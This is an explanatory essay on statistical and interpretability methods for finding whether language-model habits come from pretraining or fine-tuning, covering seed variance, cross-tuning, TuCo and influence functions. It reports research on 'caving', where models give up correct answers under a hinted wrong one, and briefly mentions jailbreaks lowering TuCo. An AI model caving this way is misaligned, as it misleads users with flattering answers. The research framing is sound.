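Suppose researchers fine-tune two base models, A and B, on each of two datasets and measure how often a habit appears. The percentages here are invented:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Base model B | 40 | 38 | 39 |
| Average | 50 | 47 | |

The base-model effect is 58 − 39 = 19 points, and the dataset effect is 50 − 47 = 3 points. With only one run in each cell, either effect could be due to chance, so these results don't establish that the base model matters six times as much as the dataset.

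Let σ be the standard deviation of the score across fine-tuning seeds, which researchers can only measure by repeating runs. With n seeds in each cell, both effects have a standard error of σ/√n. If σ is 5 and n is 1, the standard error is 5 points, so the 19-point base-model effect is nearly four standard errors from zero and the 3-point dataset effect is less than one. Researchers would need 12 seeds per cell, or 48 runs, for 3 points to be at least two standard errors. If σ were 20 and n were still 1, even the 19-point effect could easily be chance.

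More fine-tuning seeds do not remove the element of chance in pretraining. For an average over P pretraining runs, with F fine-tuning runs from each and S answers from each fine-tuned model, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_F^2}{PF}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{PFS}$$

where the three σ's describe the variation between pretraining runs, fine-tuning runs and answers. Only more pretraining runs reduce the first term. If $\sigma_P$ is 8 and each base model comes from one run, the difference between A and B has a standard error of at least 11 points, however many times researchers fine-tune them. The 19 points could still be a real difference between these two base models, but they would be weak evidence about the texts. In the 278 runs by Yang and Park, pretraining seeds mattered much more than fine-tuning seeds, so the first term can be the largest.

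The two factors can also interact, which means that the effect of the dataset depends on the base model. In the table, switching from dataset 2 to dataset 1 adds 4 points for A and 2 for B, so the interaction is only 2 points. Suppose instead that A scores 60 with dataset 1 and 40 with dataset 2, while B scores 40 with both. The base-model effect and the dataset effect are now both 10 points, but the habit is stronger only when A is trained on dataset 1. Those extra 20 points require both factors, so they can't be divided into a share from pretraining and a share from the dataset. An interaction can also hide both effects. If A scores 60 with dataset 1 and 40 with dataset 2, and B scores the reverse, the average for each model and each dataset is 50, although switching datasets changes each model's score by 20 points.

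The size of each effect also depends on which models and datasets researchers compare. Fine-tuning the same base models on two collections of ordinary assistant conversations will probably produce a small dataset effect, but replacing one collection with insecure code could produce a large one. A finding that pretraining matters more than fine-tuning may therefore not hold for other models and datasets.

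### Cross-tuning and cognitive biases

Itzhak and colleagues used a two-by-two design to study cognitive biases, with OLMo-7B and T5-11B as the base models. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a dataset of conversations, while T5's developers had used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak's group exchanged the datasets, which they called "cross-tuning", so that each base model was fine-tuned on both. They used three seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models. To save computation, they used LoRA and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2.

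The tests covered 32 biases, including loss aversion, stereotyping and the framing effect (when the wording of a choice changes the decision). An existing benchmark supplied 1,000 test cases for each of 30 biases, based on 200 management scenarios. The other two were belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and the certainty effect, which is preferring a sure outcome to an uncertain one of higher value. The group chose OLMo and T5 partly because their official fine-tuned versions had opposite biases on these two tests.

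Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by no more than two percentage points between seeds, but some biases varied far more. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo's status-quo bias after training on Tulu-2 was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 with the three seeds. T5's bias in favour of its own group after training on Flan was −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. This variation is large compared with the biases themselves, though Itzhak and colleagues call it moderate. In their published scores for OLMo trained on Tulu-2, the standard deviation between seeds averages about 0.10, and the size of a bias averages about 0.11. One fine-tuned model therefore gives a poor estimate of most individual biases. Averages over the three seeds correlated at 0.49 with the scores of the official OLMo model and at 0.59 with those of the official T5 model.

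To compare whole patterns of bias, the group treated each model's scores as a vector and asked which models lay close together. One of its measures was the silhouette score. For a single model, let a be the average distance to the other models in its group and b the average distance to the models in the other group. The score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The table shows average silhouette scores for different ways of grouping the models. The score approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. K-means is an algorithm that groups the models without using information about how they were trained.

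| Grouping | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores | Six community models |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Models from the same base resembled each other more than models fine-tuned on the same data did. K-means clustering of the scenario scores separated the models by base model, with two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that fine-tuning makes smaller adjustments.

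The comparison supports the ranking, but a silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups overlap a good deal. Models from different bases were on average only about 12% further apart than models from the same base, so much of the variation lies within the groups. The community models, which other developers made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, are useful because they did not use the group's LoRA set-up. But six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the base models could happen by chance one time in ten.

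The clearest result is for belief bias on logically valid arguments. All six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever dataset they had trained on. OLMo averaged −0.20 with Tulu-2 and −0.23 with Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 and 0.10. The base-model effect is about 0.3 and the dataset effect is less than 0.01.

Yet neither model showed its later bias before fine-tuning, when OLMo scored 0.04 on this test and T5 scored −0.03. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by saying that the bias was latent and fine-tuning brought it out. Alternatively, the test may have missed a bias the base models already had, because they could barely answer multiple-choice questions. Their MMLU accuracy was 28.6% and 23.0%, where guessing gives 25%.

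The experiment also cannot show which differences between the base models mattered. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text, and each comes from a single pretraining run, so "pretraining" here means everything that distinguishes one base model from the other.

### Why resemblance does not show cause

A strong correlation between a base model's habits and those of its fine-tuned version may come from the questions both models were asked rather than from inheritance, as with the harmful answers that Zhang's group compared. The fine-tuning data may also teach a habit that the base model already had, in which case the fine-tuned model would have shown the habit even if the base model had lacked it.

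A shared basin doesn't prove that two models saw the same text either. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 models, using eight seeds and four versions of the data. At step 200 of 9,536, three of the versions replaced one of the 256 rows in a batch with text that contained a short passage. Until that step, the four runs with the same seed were identical to the last bit. By the end, the altered runs had moved away from the unaltered run with the same seed by 44% of the typical distance between different seeds, but the loss barrier between them was only 3% of the barrier between seeds. Models that had seen the passage therefore shared a basin with models that had not, so the basin could not be used to tell them apart.

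A low loss barrier between two models mostly shows that they have a common history. Similarly, a large local volume may make a solution easier to reach, but it doesn't show why a particular run reached that solution.

Transferring a suspected cause from one model to another gives stronger evidence. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied "caving", where a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one ("I think the answer is B"). They looked at attention heads, which select the earlier tokens a network draws information from. In three post-trained models, resetting eight heads to their output without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

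To test whether post-training had built caving into these heads, the group copied some of their weights from the base model back into the post-trained model. Caving hardly changed, so those weights do not explain the difference between the two models. The test is limited because these heads still receive input from layers that post-training changed.

But post-training did matter. Llama 3.1 8B's base model rarely caved in chat format, largely because it rarely answered correctly in that format in the first place. Fine-tuning it on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, raised caving to the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples. Reinforcement learning then increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between checkpoints from before and after this stage. Each checkpoint's response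 to a suggested answer moved 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's. So this tendency appears to come from an interaction between heads that pretraining produced and post-training that made the model use them in chat, and a single label such as "from pretraining" would be incomplete.

### TuCo: measuring the fine-tuning in one response

When retraining is too expensive, researchers can compare the internal computations of the base model and the post-trained model. TuCo, short for Tuning Contribution, does this for one prompt at a time. Nuti and colleagues start from their split of each post-trained layer's output into a pretraining part, $P_l$ (the base layer's output for the same input), and a fine-tuning part, $F_l$ (the remainder). The group then adds up each part over all the layers at the last token of the prompt and compares the sizes of the two sums:

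$$\text{TuCo}=\frac{\big\|\sum_l F_l\big\|_1}{\big\|\sum_l P_l\big\|_1+\big\|\sum_l F_l\big\|_1}$$

The size of a vector here is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the pretraining parts add up to (6, −2) and the fine-tuning parts to (1, 1), the sizes are 8 and 2, and TuCo is 0.2. Calculating TuCo takes about as much computation as running the model twice.

TuCo gave sensible results in several tests. In the Llama 2 models, it was almost always lower for web text than for chat prompts. It also tended to fall when a prompt contained a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get around a model's safety training. A successful jailbreak had a lower TuCo than an unsuccessful one in 87% of random pairings for Llama 2 13B and 66% for Vicuna 13B, where chance would give 50%.

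TuCo requires the weights of both models, and it assumes that a base layer's response to the post-trained model's vectors is a fair measure of what pretraining contributes. But from the second layer on, the base model might never have produced those vectors by itself. TuCo also measures the size of fine-tuning's contribution, which can differ from its effect on the output. Suppose the summed vectors were the final scores for "yes" and "no", with a pretraining part of (5.1, 5.0) and a fine-tuning part of (0, 0.2). Fine-tuning would have reversed the answer, but TuCo would be only about 0.02. Conversely, Nuti and colleagues constructed an example in which the base and post-trained models give identical outputs but TuCo is 0.25, because fine-tuning changed the intermediate steps.

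A high TuCo does not show that fine-tuning caused a particular habit, because part of the difference it measures could concern the answer's format or politeness. TuCo also combines all the stages of post-training into one number and does not identify which examples were responsible.

### Influence functions: estimating the effect of a document

Influence functions address that last question. They estimate how a model's loss on some text, the query, would change if one training document were missing and the model trained again. Suppose the weights θ minimise the average loss over n documents. Removing document z moves the minimum by approximately

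$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The loss on query q then changes by

$$\Delta L(q)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

A positive value means that the document helped the model predict the query.

A model with one weight shows how the approximation works. Let the documents be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let the loss on each number x be ½(w − x)². The best w is their mean, 4, and the second derivative is 1. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing 10 will change w by −6/4, or −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, but the error would be tiny with thousands of numbers.

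The formula's assumptions don't hold for language models. Developers rarely train them to a minimum, and the loss is flat or curves downwards along many directions in weight space, so H may have no usable inverse. Adding a constant to the curvature solves the numerical problem, but then the formula no longer estimates the effect of removing a document. H is also far too large to compute, so every practical method approximates it.

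Removing one document at a time may also miss a cause that several documents share. If ten documents each suffice to teach a habit, removing any one of them changes nothing, so all ten receive an influence near zero even though together they cause the habit. A single document's true effect can be very small. Fifty steps after Speck and Shepard inserted their passages, models predicted the two readable ones better by 0.039 and 0.044 nats per token. By the end of training, they could no longer detect a difference. These passages appeared once and early, so the result may not apply to text that a model sees late or often.

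In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence functions against retraining. They trained GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained others on the same text without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or supported particular facts. They then tested whether influence functions could identify the removed sentences, using test sentences that only the model trained on the full text got right. To focus on the pattern itself, they ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct test sentence (such as "The boy hurt himself") minus their influence on an incorrect one (such as "The boy hurt herself").

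The results depended heavily on the pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the target pattern. For words like "himself", it was 30%, while a keyword search reached 100%. For facts, it was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in the other. When the query was a fact about Paris and France, for example, the top sentences often mentioned only one of the two. Many high-ranked sentences without the target pattern were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself".

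Sindlinger and colleagues tested only small models, and they used a single seed, so the second model may have failed to learn some of the facts by chance. But the study suggests treating a list of influential documents as a source of hypotheses to test by retraining. For example, one could rank documents by their influence on "Time is a river" minus their influence on "Time is a thief", remove the top group, retrain, and see whether the favourite metaphor changes. Such checks take a lot of compute. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), validating the estimates by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

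*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended influence functions to models with up to tens of billions of weights, but applied them only to pretrained models. The results can suggest which documents made the base model able to produce a response, but not why the finished chat model gives that response rather than another. Different attribution methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports a claim they already wanted to make.

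### Errors in measuring the tendency

All of these methods need a reliable measure of the habit, and the prompt format can distort that measure. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) concludes that post-training largely shapes a model's susceptibility to hints, because most base models rarely follow them. Gupta and colleagues show how the format could produce such a result. In their chat-format tests, post-training seemed to increase caving in four of six models. In plain text, which both base and post-trained models can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. Format may not explain the whole disagreement, but a comparison between a base model and an assistant should include a format in which both can do the task.

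Forced choices and written answers can give different results. Gupta's group usually compared the probabilities of the option letters. This method matched the written answer at least 94% of the time in the post-trained models they checked, but less often in base models. For OLMo-2, the increase in caving after post-training was significant when measured by letter probabilities (p = 0.04) but not when measured by written answers (p = 0.21). A forced choice may also suggest an action the model would never have brought up by itself.

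Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature T, each token's probability becomes proportional to its original value raised to the power 1/T. If a model gives "river" a probability of 55% and "thief" 45%, it will write "river" 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 57% at 0.7. At zero, it always picks the more likely word, so a slight preference looks like a fixed habit. A higher temperature avoids this exaggeration but adds noise. With 100 independent answers, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

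Sampling noise also combines with training noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five fine-tuning runs for each pair of model and dataset, tested at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained on the Dolly instructions scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed.

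Researchers often have another language model score the answers, which adds that model's errors to the results. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's harmfulness scores with human scores for 200 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.60. GPT-5.4's scores matched those of two other judge models about as well on 1,000 answers. The group takes this as evidence that its judge is reliable. The judge is probably good enough to detect a strong trend across hundreds of answers, but not to classify a single answer with confidence. The correlation also doesn't show whether the model's scores or the human scores were wrong, since two people might also disagree when scoring harm from 0 to 100. And judge models' scores may agree because the models share the same errors.

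A judge's random errors mostly average out over many answers, but errors that favour one kind of model do not. Suppose 5% of the answers from both a base model and its post-trained version are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 10% of the base model's harmless answers because they ramble, but only 2% of the post-trained model's tidier ones, the measured rates will be 14% and 6.4%. Post-training will seem to have more than halved the rate of harmful answers, although it changed only their style. Researchers can detect this error by having people score a sample of answers from each model, then checking the judge against those scores separately for each model.
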